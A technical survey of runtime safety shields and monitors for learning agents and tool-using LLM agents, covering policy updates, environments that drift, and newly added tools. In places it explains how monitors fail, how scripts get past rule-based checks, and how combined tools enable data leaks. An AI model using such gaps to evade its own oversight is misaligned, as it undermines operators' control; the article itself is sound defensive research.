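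Heck and colleagues show that a shield that permits two policies also permits any mixture that follows one of them in some situations and the other elsewhere. Suppose an agent's old policy is fatal only in one state and its new policy only in another. A half-finished update could leave the agent following the old policy in the first state and the new one in the second, which would be fatal in both. A shield that permitted both policies would also permit this mixture, so approving the policies before and after an update does not rule out a more dangerous one in between.

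They also offer a practical compromise, a shield that starts out strict and becomes more permissive as it processes recorded situations and actions, for example from a log file, while always enforcing the overall limit. This shield can need a lot of data. It will probably block more of a new policy's actions at first if the policy reaches unrecorded situations, but this is acceptable because it keeps the guarantee.

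### Detectors calibrated on the old policy

Some safety layers contain a statistical detector, a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when a score is unusually high. *Conformal prediction* sets the alarm threshold so that the error rate is known. Engineers collect *N* scores during normal operation and sort them from smallest to largest. For an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 99 scores and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th score. A new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when added to the other 99, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five.

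The argument works for any distribution of scores, even with a poor predictor, but it requires the scores to be *exchangeable*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. After a policy update, the 99 old scores come from the old policy and the new score from the updated one. If behaviour has shifted, the new score may be far more likely to land near the top.

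*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. The score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the threshold becomes the radius of the zone. How pedestrians moved in front of a slow car is poor evidence of how they will move in front of an accelerating one. The problem is also circular, because the radius affects how the car drives, which affects how pedestrians move, which determines what the radius should be.

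Suppose that pedestrians' deviations under the old policy are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres. A zone with a 5% error rate then has a radius of 1.9 metres. If the agent drives more abruptly under the new policy and deviations are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 metres, 24% of pedestrians leave that zone.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restore the guarantee by recalibrating under each policy and adding a margin before the next update. The margin grows with the size of the policy change. To compute it, engineers need a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and this limit is an assumption about the environment. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced the data, and adds an offset for the next policy.

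Recalibration also takes a lot of data. In the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a corrected rate replaces the error rate α:

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*N*)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the calibration itself fails. For α = 5% and δ = 1%, the corrected rate is positive only if *N* is at least 922. The agent would have to complete over 900 runs under one unchanged policy before each update, which rules out this method for an agent that updates every few minutes.

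*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy may move from a safe one. An agent cannot predict how the world will respond to a new policy, but it can compute how likely the old and new policies are to choose each action. The method uses data from the safe policy to cap the ratio between these probabilities. With a cap of 5, the new policy could choose an action roughly 5% of the time if the safe policy chooses it 1% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the agent meets the same mix of situations as before and engineers can calculate the probabilities exactly.

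### What the logs show

The intervention rate is the easiest figure to log, but it is often misread. A falling rate may mean that the agent has learned to avoid danger, or that it has learned to act just inside the limit. Engineers can tell these apart by also recording how close the permitted actions come to the limit, for instance the share whose risk is within 10% of it.

| Problem | Rate of interventions | Share of actions near the limit | Further check |
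|---|---|---|---|
| The agent depends on the shield | Stays high after long training | Often high | Run the agent without the shield in a simulator |
| The agent works at the edge of the winning region | Low or falling | Rises | Test sensors and model at the levels where the agent now operates |
| The agent uses its full risk allowance | Low or falling | Rises sharply | Add up the risk over each run |
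| A detector has lost its calibration | Can rise or fall | May not change | Compare the share of scores above the threshold with the stated error rate |

For the third row, the useful figure to add up is each action's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the safest action available. Adding up the full risks would count the same danger repeatedly. If the model is right and the risk covers the agent's whole future, the probability of a violation is at most the risk at the start plus the average total excess per run.

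The check in the last row works only if the true outcome becomes known. A pedestrian's path is on record after each trip, so it would soon be clear if 24 trips in 100 left the zone when only 5 were expected to. A steady alarm rate gives little reassurance about a detector if nobody discovers its misses.

With a preemptive shield, the agent never proposes a forbidden action, so the number of overrides is always zero and engineers need a different log. They can record how much probability the policy would have given to the forbidden actions if the shield had not removed them. With either kind of shield, the figures from before and after an update are comparable only if both policies face the same situations, so it helps to run every new policy from the same fixed set of simulated starting states.

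## When the environment model stops being accurate

Running each new policy from the same simulated starting states can reveal changes in the policy but not in the real tank. Suppose the water company raises the pressure in the mains, so the open valve now lets in 3 litres a second instead of at most 2. The policy and the shield have not changed, but the shield's limit of 93 litres is now too high. Opening the valve still commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, so the highest safe level for opening it has dropped to 99 − 3 × 3 = 90 litres.

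### Comparing the model with what happens

A *model monitor* is a runtime monitor that compares each observed change of state with the changes that the model permits. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, derive such monitors from verified models with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The models describe the world in differential equations, but the monitor is an arithmetic formula that a computer can evaluate at every step. The tank's monitor would be a short formula that checks whether, within one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open or falls by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed.

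Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and nobody draws any water. One second later, the level is 96 litres. A rise of 3 litres does not fit the model, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first opportunity. But the valve has to stay open for another two seconds, and the level reaches 102 litres, because the shield allowed the valve to open without enough margin to act on an alarm.

People who draw water can also hide the stronger inflow for a while:

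| Water drawn | Level after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96, 99, 102 | At 96 litres |
| 1 litre in the first second | 95, 98, 101 | At 98 litres |
| 1 litre in each of the first two seconds | 95, 97, 100 | At 100 litres |
| 1 litre in every second | 95, 97, 99 | None |

In the last row, the old model is wrong, but the tank stays within its limits and every observation fits the model. If the monitor raises no alarm, that therefore means only that no observation has contradicted the model so far.

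An alarm helps only if some response can still prevent the overflow. Suppose a fallback controller may close the valve immediately, despite the extra wear. This works at 96 or 98 litres, but at 100 it is too late. Lowering the shield's upper limit from 99 litres to 98 solves the problem by adding 1 litre of margin. Every second that fits the model then ends at 98 litres or less. The first second that doesn't fit brings at most 1 litre more than the model allows, so it ends at 99 litres or less, and the fallback can then close the valve. If the fallback had to respect the three-second rule, the shield would need the full 3 litres of margin. In both cases, designers have to estimate in advance how wrong the model might be.

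Measurement errors make detection harder. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield for agents that see only images. Its proof assumes that the model of the safety-relevant motion is correct and that the vision system locates every object to within a known distance. If each reading of the tank's level can be off by half a litre, a true rise of 2 litres can look like a rise of 3. To avoid false alarms, a monitor then has to accept measured rises of up to 3 litres, so it will often miss the stronger inflow. When it raises an alarm, engineers still have to find out whether the water supply or the sensor has changed.

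### Discarding models that turn out to be false

One way to repair the shield is to prepare several models before deployment. In Fulton and Platzer's method, each model comes with a proof that its controller keeps the system safe. At every step, the algorithm

1. discards every model whose monitor rejects the last observed change,
2. finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models, and
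3. lets the agent choose among these actions.

*Verification-preserving model updates* produce new models by changing a model and its proof together, so that the proof remains valid for the new model. One update adds noise to the equations, another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and a third learns linear equations from recorded data. These updates take a lot of computation, so they are easiest to apply at design time.

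The method guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the initial models is accurate. The accurate model permits every change that really happens, so the algorithm never discards it. The agent can therefore only take actions that are safe under the accurate model. (The proof also requires that in every state at least one action is safe under all the remaining models.)

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another car while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the car never crashed with this method, but crashed 204 times with one of their earlier methods.

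Designers need to choose the models carefully. Suppose the designers of the tank add a second model in which up to 3 litres flow in per second. No observation can rule out this model, because it permits everything that the original model permits, so the limit for opening the valve stays at 90 litres. A narrower second model, with an inflow between 2.5 and 3 litres per second, works better. If the level rises by only 1 litre in a second with the valve open, the algorithm can discard this model and raise the limit to 93 litres. A variant of the algorithm actively looks for such evidence by favouring actions that are safe under all the models and could rule one out.

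However, the algorithm discards models permanently, which suits an environment that is unknown but doesn't change. If the pressure in the mains rises only after a month, the algorithm will already have discarded the model with the strong inflow. The first rise of 3 litres then eliminates the original model too, leaving the set empty. Every action is now trivially "safe under all the remaining models", so the published algorithm, taken literally, would allow the agent to do anything, as the tank's shield does in its paradise state. An empty set should therefore also trigger the fallback controller.

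Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that restores the full set of models whenever the agent completes a subtask. In their example, a car first crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian. The reset is safe only if the car's state at that moment is a safe starting point under every model that could apply next. In the tank example, this condition rules out a reset just after the valve has opened at 93 litres.

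### Re-estimating probabilities from recent data

A shield for an environment that keeps changing can give more weight to recent observations. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, tried this with simulated traffic lights. For each traffic situation and light setting, their software keeps a count α for every situation that could come next. After each observation, it updates the counts and estimates the probability of outcome *j* as follows:

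αⱼ ← λαⱼ + 1 if outcome *j* occurred, and αⱼ ← λαⱼ otherwise

*P*(*j*) = αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ

The factor λ is below 1, so old observations gradually lose weight. In an example with 162 possible outcomes, all counts start at 1 and λ is 0.9. A single observation raises the estimated probability of the observed outcome from 0.6% to 1.3%.

The software computed a new shield from these estimates every 500 seconds. Pranger and colleagues also suggest a statistical test for changes in the average queue length, so that the software would not have to recompute the shield when traffic is steady. In their first experiment, 65% of arriving cars suddenly came from one direction, and the lights' fixed timing could not handle the traffic. The adaptive shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude, although those with a high penalty for overruling the lights needed several updates before they began to help.

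The new method computed a shield in 15 seconds for queues of up to 30 cars per road. An older method took 632 seconds for queues of up to 9 cars and did not finish within 900 seconds for 10. The older method treats the traffic-light controller as an opponent that might issue any command. The new one models the commands as random, with probabilities estimated from the controller's past behaviour, so its shield depends on the controller's policy. If the controller learns, the shield's model becomes outdated even if the traffic stays the same.

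The shield also has a weaker aim than the tank's. It minimises a long-run average cost that combines unbalanced queues with the penalty for interventions, and it does not guarantee safety in any single event. Forgetting is a problem for rare dangers. With λ = 0.9, an outcome's count shrinks from 1 to about 0.005 if the outcome does not occur in 50 observations of the same situation. This makes sense for last week's roadworks but not for a pressure surge that happens once a year. Maintainers of a worst-case shield can use recent data to add possibilities to the model, but they should not remove a possibility just because it hasn't occurred lately.

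### Proving one shield for a family of environments

Another way to avoid a new proof after each change is to prove the shield for many environments at once. In the method of Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, designers leave some quantities in the model unknown. The shield's limits are then formulas that contain bounds on these quantities, and the proof covers every value within the bounds. Suppose the tank's inflow is constant but unknown, and *q* is an upper bound on it. The agent may then open the valve at

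99 − 3*q*

litres or less. With *q* = 3, the limit is 90 litres. If measurements show that the inflow is at most 2.2 litres a second, the limit rises to 92.4 immediately, without a new proof.

Feng and colleagues apply this to a train that has to stop before a fixed point but whose brakes respond imprecisely. If the driver commands a deceleration *B*, the train's actual deceleration is at least *θB* − *φ*, where *θ* is a lower bound on how strongly the brakes respond and *φ* is an upper bound on a constant error. From speed *v*, the train stops within a distance of *v*²/(2(*θB* − *φ*)). Suppose *B* is 1 metre per second squared and the speed is 20 metres per second. With *θ* = 0.5 and *φ* = 0.1, the shield has to reserve 500 metres for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to *θ* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.05, the shield has to reserve about 235 metres.

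Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability ε of being wrong. The safety margin for noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* when *n* measurements are averaged. The designers set a total error budget, for example one in a million, and each update uses part of it. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing and the shield remains valid. The part of the software that plans the updates has no access to the measured values, and no measurement counts twice. Otherwise, an agent could keep measuring until it got a result that loosened the shield.

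The method guarantees that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the real environment fits the model for some value of the unknowns and the noise has the stated distribution. The guarantee covers one episode. If the agent starts again with a fresh risk budget, possibly in a different environment, the risks add up. Most of the tests used a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode. An agent that starts an episode every minute would start about 526,000 a year, so the upper bound on its yearly risk would be about 5%.

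No shielded agent crashed in any of the four simulated case studies, whereas the unshielded agents crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training. The shields slowed training by at most 15%. Agents also performed better with these shields than with shields whose bounds never changed. In one task, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, but it never learned to cross when the shield's bounds were fixed.

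Within an episode, the bounds on constants such as *θ* can only get tighter. If the brakes wear out after the shield has measured them, the old bound is wrong and the shield lets the train brake too late. Feng and colleagues solve a similar problem for tracks with an unknown slope. In their method, designers specify how quickly the slope can change with distance, and the shield loosens its bound to match as the train moves. In principle, designers could treat brake wear the same way if they knew how fast the brakes can deteriorate.

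### Repairing the specification

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for when a change makes the original rules impossible to follow. When a checker detects that an assumption about the environment no longer holds, the system pauses the agent. A learning program then weakens the assumptions so that they allow what has just happened. A second program tests whether a shield can still enforce all the rules under the new assumptions. If not, the learning program weakens some of the rules as well, and the second program computes the new shield.

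One test involved a pump in a mine. The pump had to run after the water rose too high, and it had to be off after methane appeared, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the two rules contradicted each other. The repaired specification requires pumping only if there is no methane.

A shield that enforced both original rules met the specification throughout training but failed once high water and methane coincided. The adaptive shield succeeded in every evaluation run, with only slightly lower rewards. The paper defines success as compliance with the *repaired* rules, so the mine may still have had high water at times.

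The tank example shows why it matters which rule a repair weakens. Suppose the level has reached 96 litres one second after the valve opened, and 3 litres are still flowing in every second. No action can satisfy both the three-second rule and the limit on the water level. A repair could drop either rule and still be formally correct, but operators would accept some wear on the valve to avoid a flood. Engineers should therefore rank the rules before deployment. Each repair is a readable change to a formula, so a person can inspect it. However, an assumption repaired to allow an inflow of 3 litres per second does not cover 4, so the next unexpected change may require another repair.

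Specification repair needs less foresight than the other methods. Fulton and Platzer need an accurate model in their initial set, Feng and colleagues need the right equations with only some numbers missing, and Pranger and colleagues need a complete list of possible outcomes. If the designers did not foresee the true environment, the guarantee no longer applies. Specification repair can change the logical form of an assumption, but it still uses a fixed set of variables. If another explosive gas enters the mine and no variable represents it, the checker cannot detect the problem and the repair never starts.

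### Protecting the system until the new shield is ready

The system needs protection while engineers compute a new shield. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) measured how long the computation takes in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their software searches for a simple program that imitates the neural network, and then for a boundary that this program provably never crosses. The simple program is the fallback controller, and it takes over whenever the network's next action would cross the boundary.

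Zhu and colleagues built shields for 15 control problems on a desktop computer, taking between 41 and 1,217 seconds for each. They then changed some of the environments and built new shields without retraining the networks. When they made the pole that a cart had to balance 15 centimetres longer, building the new shield took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500. With the longer pole, the unshielded network failed in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the new shield prevented these failures by intervening only 8 times.

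The 239 seconds is short compared with retraining, but the cart needs a new command every hundredth of a second, so the network makes 23,900 decisions in that time. The figure also excludes the time needed to notice and measure the change, because the software received the pole's new length as an input.

More recent methods shorten the wait for an updated shield but do not always remove it. Feng and colleagues do the difficult proofs in advance, so their shield can adjust within a single control step. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* describes a method that recomputes the shield during operation, but notes that the repair loop can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

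If the environment keeps changing while the agent is paused, the fallback has to keep controlling the system, not just shut it off. For example, if a tank's valve stays open, an inflow of 3 litres a second fills the empty tank in about half a minute. Closing the valve at 96 litres prevents an overflow, but with heavy use the tank reaches its lower limit 95 seconds later, well before a 239-second computation would finish.

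The fallback can be a crude rule, such as opening the valve when the level falls to 10 litres and closing it when the level reaches 80. This rule keeps the tank safe for any inflow between 1 and 19 litres a second. It may waste heating energy, but that hardly matters for a few minutes. The wide margins make the rule useful here, because a fallback designed around the old inflow could fail at the same moment as the shield.

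In the first example, the shield takes less than a second to compute, and a faster computer would not have saved the tank. At 96 litres, with the valve locked open for two more seconds, the current state is already outside the corrected model's winning region. Before a new shield takes over, the software should check that the system is inside the new winning region. If it isn't, the fallback has to bring it there first, even if this means breaking a less important rule.

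### When the agent causes the change

An agent can also make the model inaccurate through actions the shield permits. Suppose pressure builds in the pipe while the valve is closed, and after ten minutes of closure the first second of inflow brings 3 litres. The early policy opens the valve every few minutes, so the surge never occurs. Later, the agent learns to keep the valve closed for longer and causes the surge. A shield that started with several models may already have discarded the one with the strong inflow, based on sound evidence from the early policy.

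It is better to let the model track how long the valve has been closed than to widen it to an inflow of 3 litres at all times, which would be safe but needlessly strict. After a long closure, the three seconds of inflow can bring 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 litres, so the shield must forbid opening the valve above 92 litres. After a short closure, 93 is still safe. The shield can then account for the consequences of the agent's behaviour in advance.

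An automatic repair can give the agent an incentive to break an assumption. In the mine, the repaired specification no longer requires pumping when methane is present. The agent in the published experiment controls only the pump, but suppose it also controlled the ventilation and that pumping used energy. It could then save energy by letting methane build up and leaving the pump off, and ordinary training would push it to do so. The shield would allow this because the repaired specification permits the pump to stay off.

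Maintainers can test whether the agent's behaviour is making an assumption fail by comparing how often the assumption fails under the agent and under the fallback controller, in similar conditions. If it fails only while the agent is in control, the agent is the likely cause. In that case, restricting the actions that lead to the failure, or returning to an earlier policy, is safer than weakening the rules.

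## When the agent gains a new tool or action

In all the changes so far, the agent could still only open and close one valve. Suppose a technician now connects the agent to a second inlet but does not update the shield. This inlet lets in 1 litre a second whenever the agent opens it. The action interface no longer lists everything the agent can do, so the assumption of a complete action set is false.

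The shield cannot close the second inlet, so it would have to treat the extra water as part of the environment. The level can then rise by a litre every second even with the main valve closed, because sometimes nobody draws any water. This is true at every level, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Closing the main valve at 93 litres only delays the overflow by seven seconds:

93 + 7 × 1 = 100

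The old shield keeps applying the same limits. A model monitor immediately raises an alarm if the water level rises while the main valve is closed. When the valve is open, a rise of 3 litres in one second could come from a second inlet or from higher mains pressure, so engineers have to check both the agent's connections and the water supply.

The crude fallback rule that closes the main valve at 80 litres doesn't help either. If the agent has left the second inlet open and nobody draws water, the tank overflows 20 seconds later.

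### Control the new action, limit it or remove it

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the second inlet. If the agent needs it, engineers can put it under the shield's control and solve the game again with four combined actions instead of two. Assume that the second inlet can open or close every second without wear. The new limits are then:

- The agent may open the main valve at 93 litres or less if the second inlet is closed, as before.
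- It may open both at 92 litres or less, because the first second can bring 3 litres and the next two can bring 2 each once the shield has closed the second inlet.
- It may open the second inlet alone at 98 litres or less.

When the tank is nearly empty, the new inlet gives the agent more freedom. The old shield forbids closing the main valve below 4 litres. The new shield can allow this down to 1 litre if the second inlet opens at the same time, because that inlet supplies 1 litre a second, which matches the strongest outflow.

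This is because an extra move for the system can only enlarge the winning region, as long as the old moves stay available, while an extra move for the environment can only shrink it. The same pipe can therefore make the tank easier to protect if the shield controls it, or impossible to protect if the shield doesn't.

Engineers can also limit an action that the shield does not control. If the second inlet draws on a 5-litre canister that only a person can refill, the shield can reserve 5 litres for it and lower the limit for opening the main valve from 93 to 88. A spending limit on a payment tool works the same way.

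Re-synthesizing the tank's shield takes little computation, but someone has to start it. In the workflow that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the software computes the shield once, before training begins, so an action added later requires a new run. Noticing that the agent has a new action is harder than rerunning the synthesis.

### Block unknown tools by default

Maintainers of an agent that calls software tools need complete mediation, which means that every call with an effect passes through the check, and *deny-by-default*, which means that the check refuses any tool it has no entry for. A list of forbidden tools instead lets every new tool through until somebody adds it to the list. Either kind of list will have gaps, but a gap in a list of permitted tools blocks a task, which a user will probably report, while a gap in a list of forbidden tools may stay unnoticed until something goes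 wrong.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to test and a response. The response can stop the action, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
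end
```

One rule written in the AgentSpec language lets an agent send money to family members but requires the user to confirm any other transfer. If the operators later add a second payment tool called `PayInvoice`, its calls do not trigger this rule, and AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule. AgentSpec also has a general trigger that fires before every action. Maintainers can use it to block every tool missing from an approved list, but they have to write that rule themselves.

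The Python checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, called gates, also allow a call if no gate rejects it. If a gate crashes, the call is still allowed, so that a faulty gate does not block legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment with a fixed set of tools. But after an update that renames a database field, a gate could crash on every call and never block anything, and the only sign would be an error in the log. For tools that can do lasting damage, it is safer to block the call when a gate crashes.

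Complete mediation is difficult because new actions reach an agent by many routes. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists plugins, skills, protocol servers and sub-agents as extensions that can give an agent more actions than its user expected. A protocol server is a program that offers tools through a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol. The server's owner can add a tool without changing the agent or the shield.

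In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the model only proposes actions, and the surrounding application decides whether to execute them. Tools from different sources all go through the same permission check. Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, but the shared check gives engineers a single place to enforce one.

### Check effects when a tool can run code

A list of approved tools gives little protection once one of them can run arbitrary code. A Python interpreter is one entry on the list, but the agent can use it to delete files, send data or start other programs. AgentSpec intercepts the call that starts the interpreter, but not each operation the program then performs.

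Wang and colleagues inspect a program's code before it runs. One rule flags programs that both contact an address outside an approved list and output what they receive. The researchers consider this a sufficient first safeguard, but note that tracing how data move through the program would make it more accurate.

*AutoSpec*, a later paper by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), shows how easily such rules miss actions they are meant to catch. In one example, a rule against destructive commands misses a deletion made through a different library function. In another, a script gets past a rule on network calls by reaching the network through a second program. Maintainers can add a rule for each case, but there are unlimited ways to write a program with the same effect.

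Engineers therefore need to check the effects themselves, at a point that the program cannot avoid:

| Effect | Check on the program's text | Check on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Look for commands that delete or overwrite | The operating system gives the program access to one folder |
| Network | Look for web addresses | All traffic goes through a gateway with a list of permitted addresses |
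| Credentials | Look for the names of password files | A separate service adds the password to approved requests, so the program never has it |
| Payments | Look for calls to a payment tool | The payment service enforces limits on amounts and recipients |

The checks in the last column work however the agent writes its code, as long as that code cannot change or bypass them. They also make the action interface small again, because the shield has to represent only the files, addresses, credentials and payments that a program can reach, rather than every possible program.

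Rules about effects also need fewer updates. One gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* blocks any write to a record that the agent has not read in the current session. If the software marks every tool that can write, the gate covers new write tools without changes to its rule.

However, a check on a program's effects often lacks context. A gateway can detect that a program is sending data to a permitted address, but it may be unable to determine whether the data are private if they are encrypted. Ma and colleagues treat isolating the running program as one layer of protection, alongside rules, trained classifiers and human supervision.

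### Tools that are safe only separately

Even a complete check of each tool on its own can miss a danger that comes from combining tools. An agent cannot leak private files if it can read them but has no connection to the outside, or if it can send web requests but has no access to the files. With both tools, it can read a file and send the contents to a stranger. Ma and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent reads credentials and then calls an outside service.

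Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. He describes a system by a set of capabilities and a set of rules, each of which states which capabilities together produce a new one. The *closure* cl(*A*) of a set *A* contains everything that the system can reach from *A* by applying the rules. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, *A* is safe when

cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

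In the example, the only rule is that reading and sending together make a leak possible:

cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

The first two sets are safe, but their union is not. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents and develop algorithms for checking a set of tools.

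Checking every pair of tools is not enough either. Suppose an agent can read private files and edit drafts of web pages, and its operators want to add a tool that publishes drafts. There are two rules. Reading and editing together can produce a draft with private data, and such a draft together with the publishing tool can produce a leak. Any two of the three tools are safe, but all three are not. The closure algorithm finds this as follows:

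1. For each rule, it counts the capabilities that are still missing. Both rules start at two.
2. It goes through the agent's three tools and lowers the counts. The first rule now has nothing missing, and the second still lacks the draft with private data.
3. It applies the first rule and adds that draft to the set.
4. This brings the second rule's count to zero, so the algorithm adds the leak.
5. It stops when no rule adds anything new, and reports the set as unsafe because it contains a forbidden capability.

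The check's running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* is the number of rules, and each rule requires at most *k* capabilities. Maintainers can therefore repeat the check whenever the agent gains a tool or they discover a new rule. A new rule leaves the closure unchanged if the agent does not yet have everything the rule requires.

In this model, removing a tool requires no new check, because every subset of a safe set is safe. But maintainers have to account for the data the agent already holds. If it has kept a copy of the private files in its memory, removing the reading tool does not make the sending tool safe.

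The same theorem applies to groups of agents. Spera combines the capabilities of all agents in a group and tests whether the combined set contains one of the smallest unsafe combinations. Under this test, an agent that only reads and an agent that only sends are safe individually but unsafe as a pair. Finding all the smallest unsafe combinations can be very slow, but engineers can do it in advance.

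Two agents that can exchange data are in practice a pair, even if they do so through a channel nobody planned, such as a folder both can open. Engineers should therefore treat the capabilities of separate agents as combined unless they have tested the isolation between them.

#### How often combinations matter

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). A joint dependency means that a step needs several earlier results, as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The finding suggests that a model of an agent's tools will often be wrong if it only links one tool to the next. The 42.6% does not measure how often combinations of tools are dangerous, because most joint dependencies are harmless.

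The number is also uncertain. For the first benchmark, a program inferred the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the records. Tests on two further datasets were still pending. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and according to the paper, a provisional patent protects the methods. Independent researchers should repeat the measurement, but the theorem doesn't depend on it, and anyone can verify the theorem from the three-line example.

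A more basic limitation is that somebody has to know the dangerous combinations. If nobody has written down that reading and sending can together produce a leak, the algorithm reports the pair as safe. The tank's model has the same weakness when it lacks an action, except that here the missing item is a combination of actions.

The closure can also be too strict. Many useful agents need both private files and web access, and the closure establishes only that a leak is possible. A shield can allow the combination and track what the agent has done. The agent may send web requests until it reads a private file, and after that it may contact only approved addresses. The record of what the agent has read becomes part of the shield's state, like the time since the tank's valve last moved.

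The sequence of actions then matters. If the agent has to buy supplies from an unapproved website and summarise a private file, it should buy the supplies first. A shield that plans ahead can flag this before the agent opens the file, whereas a rule that checks only past events would let the agent open the file and then block the purchase.

### Rules written by hand and rules that change

Somebody has to write the rules for a new tool, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this.

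**Hand-written rules.** Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and report that these stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. Their counts by category add up to 333 flagged programs, of which human reviewers let 58 through as harmless. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous outcome in the test, and the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks used in the test.

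In another test, OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules from a few examples. On new cases of the same kinds, these rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards. For driving, o1 received no example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios.

Ma and colleagues argue that fixed rules become outdated as operators add tools and change models. Their method starts from expert rules and past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules misjudge and searches for the conditions that best separate missed dangers from false alarms. It then edits the rules by adding or removing conditions, creating exceptions or adding new rules.

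In one example, a rule blocks every network call and wrongly stops nine harmless scripts that install software packages. The method adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a script that the rules missed, which sends out credentials, and adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside address.

Expert rules written in AgentSpec missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs on household tasks from the benchmark that Wang and colleagues had used. These tests used a newer agent and new safety labels, so the result is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' result, but the two show how much a rule set can depend on the cases its writers had in mind. On code, the expert rules missed only one unsafe run but raised 31 false alarms.

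The learned rules missed 3 unsafe household runs and raised 4 false alarms. For code, they caught everything unsafe and raised 2 false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 at best, rose from 0.493 to 0.933 for the household and from 0.698 to 0.980 for code.

The household result is probably too favourable. Ma and colleagues describe the test runs as separate from those used for learning, but 52 is the number of unsafe runs in the entire household dataset. In another test, rules learned from 70% of the tasks scored 0.842 for the household and 0.957 for code on the remaining 30%.

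The method also depends on a fixed vocabulary of 16 to 24 conditions per domain, such as "carrying liquid" or "writes to a system file". Engineers have to add new conditions for a new tool, because the method can only learn rules that its vocabulary can express. The mine's specification repair had the same problem with a gas that no variable represented.

**Guards that change with experience.** A guard is a model that judges whether an agent's action is dangerous. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, keep the agent's own model fixed and update the protection around it. After every task, their software revises written instructions, memories and permissions. Less often, it also retrains the guard. They tested this on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, many of which included deliberate attacks:

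| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| The new system without any updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Best earlier method that updates itself | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| The new system with updated instructions and a fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| The new system with both updated | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the written instructions and permissions, which people can read. One task in seven still ended unsafely. After every task, the software also received the benchmark's label of the outcome as safe or unsafe, whereas operators of a real agent often don't find out about a leak for weeks, if at all.

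Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, describe a guardrail that writes its own checking programs, stores them, and reuses or combines them when a similar risk appears. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across three benchmarks. When the researchers restricted it to a fixed list of risk categories, its score on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64, which supports their view that fixed lists miss new risks.

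However, the new checking programs were themselves new tools for the safety layer, and on average over 20% of them contained security flaws. A separate auditing step reduced this share from 44.8% to 8.2% in the worst case that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, although another language model judged what counted as a flaw.

For someone adding a tool, these methods differ mainly in when protection starts. Maintainers can put a hand-written rule in place before the agent first calls the tool. Methods that learn from past runs need examples, so they may learn about a danger only after it has caused harm. Yang and colleagues' checks can cover a new risk when it first appears, but they need an audit before anyone relies on them.

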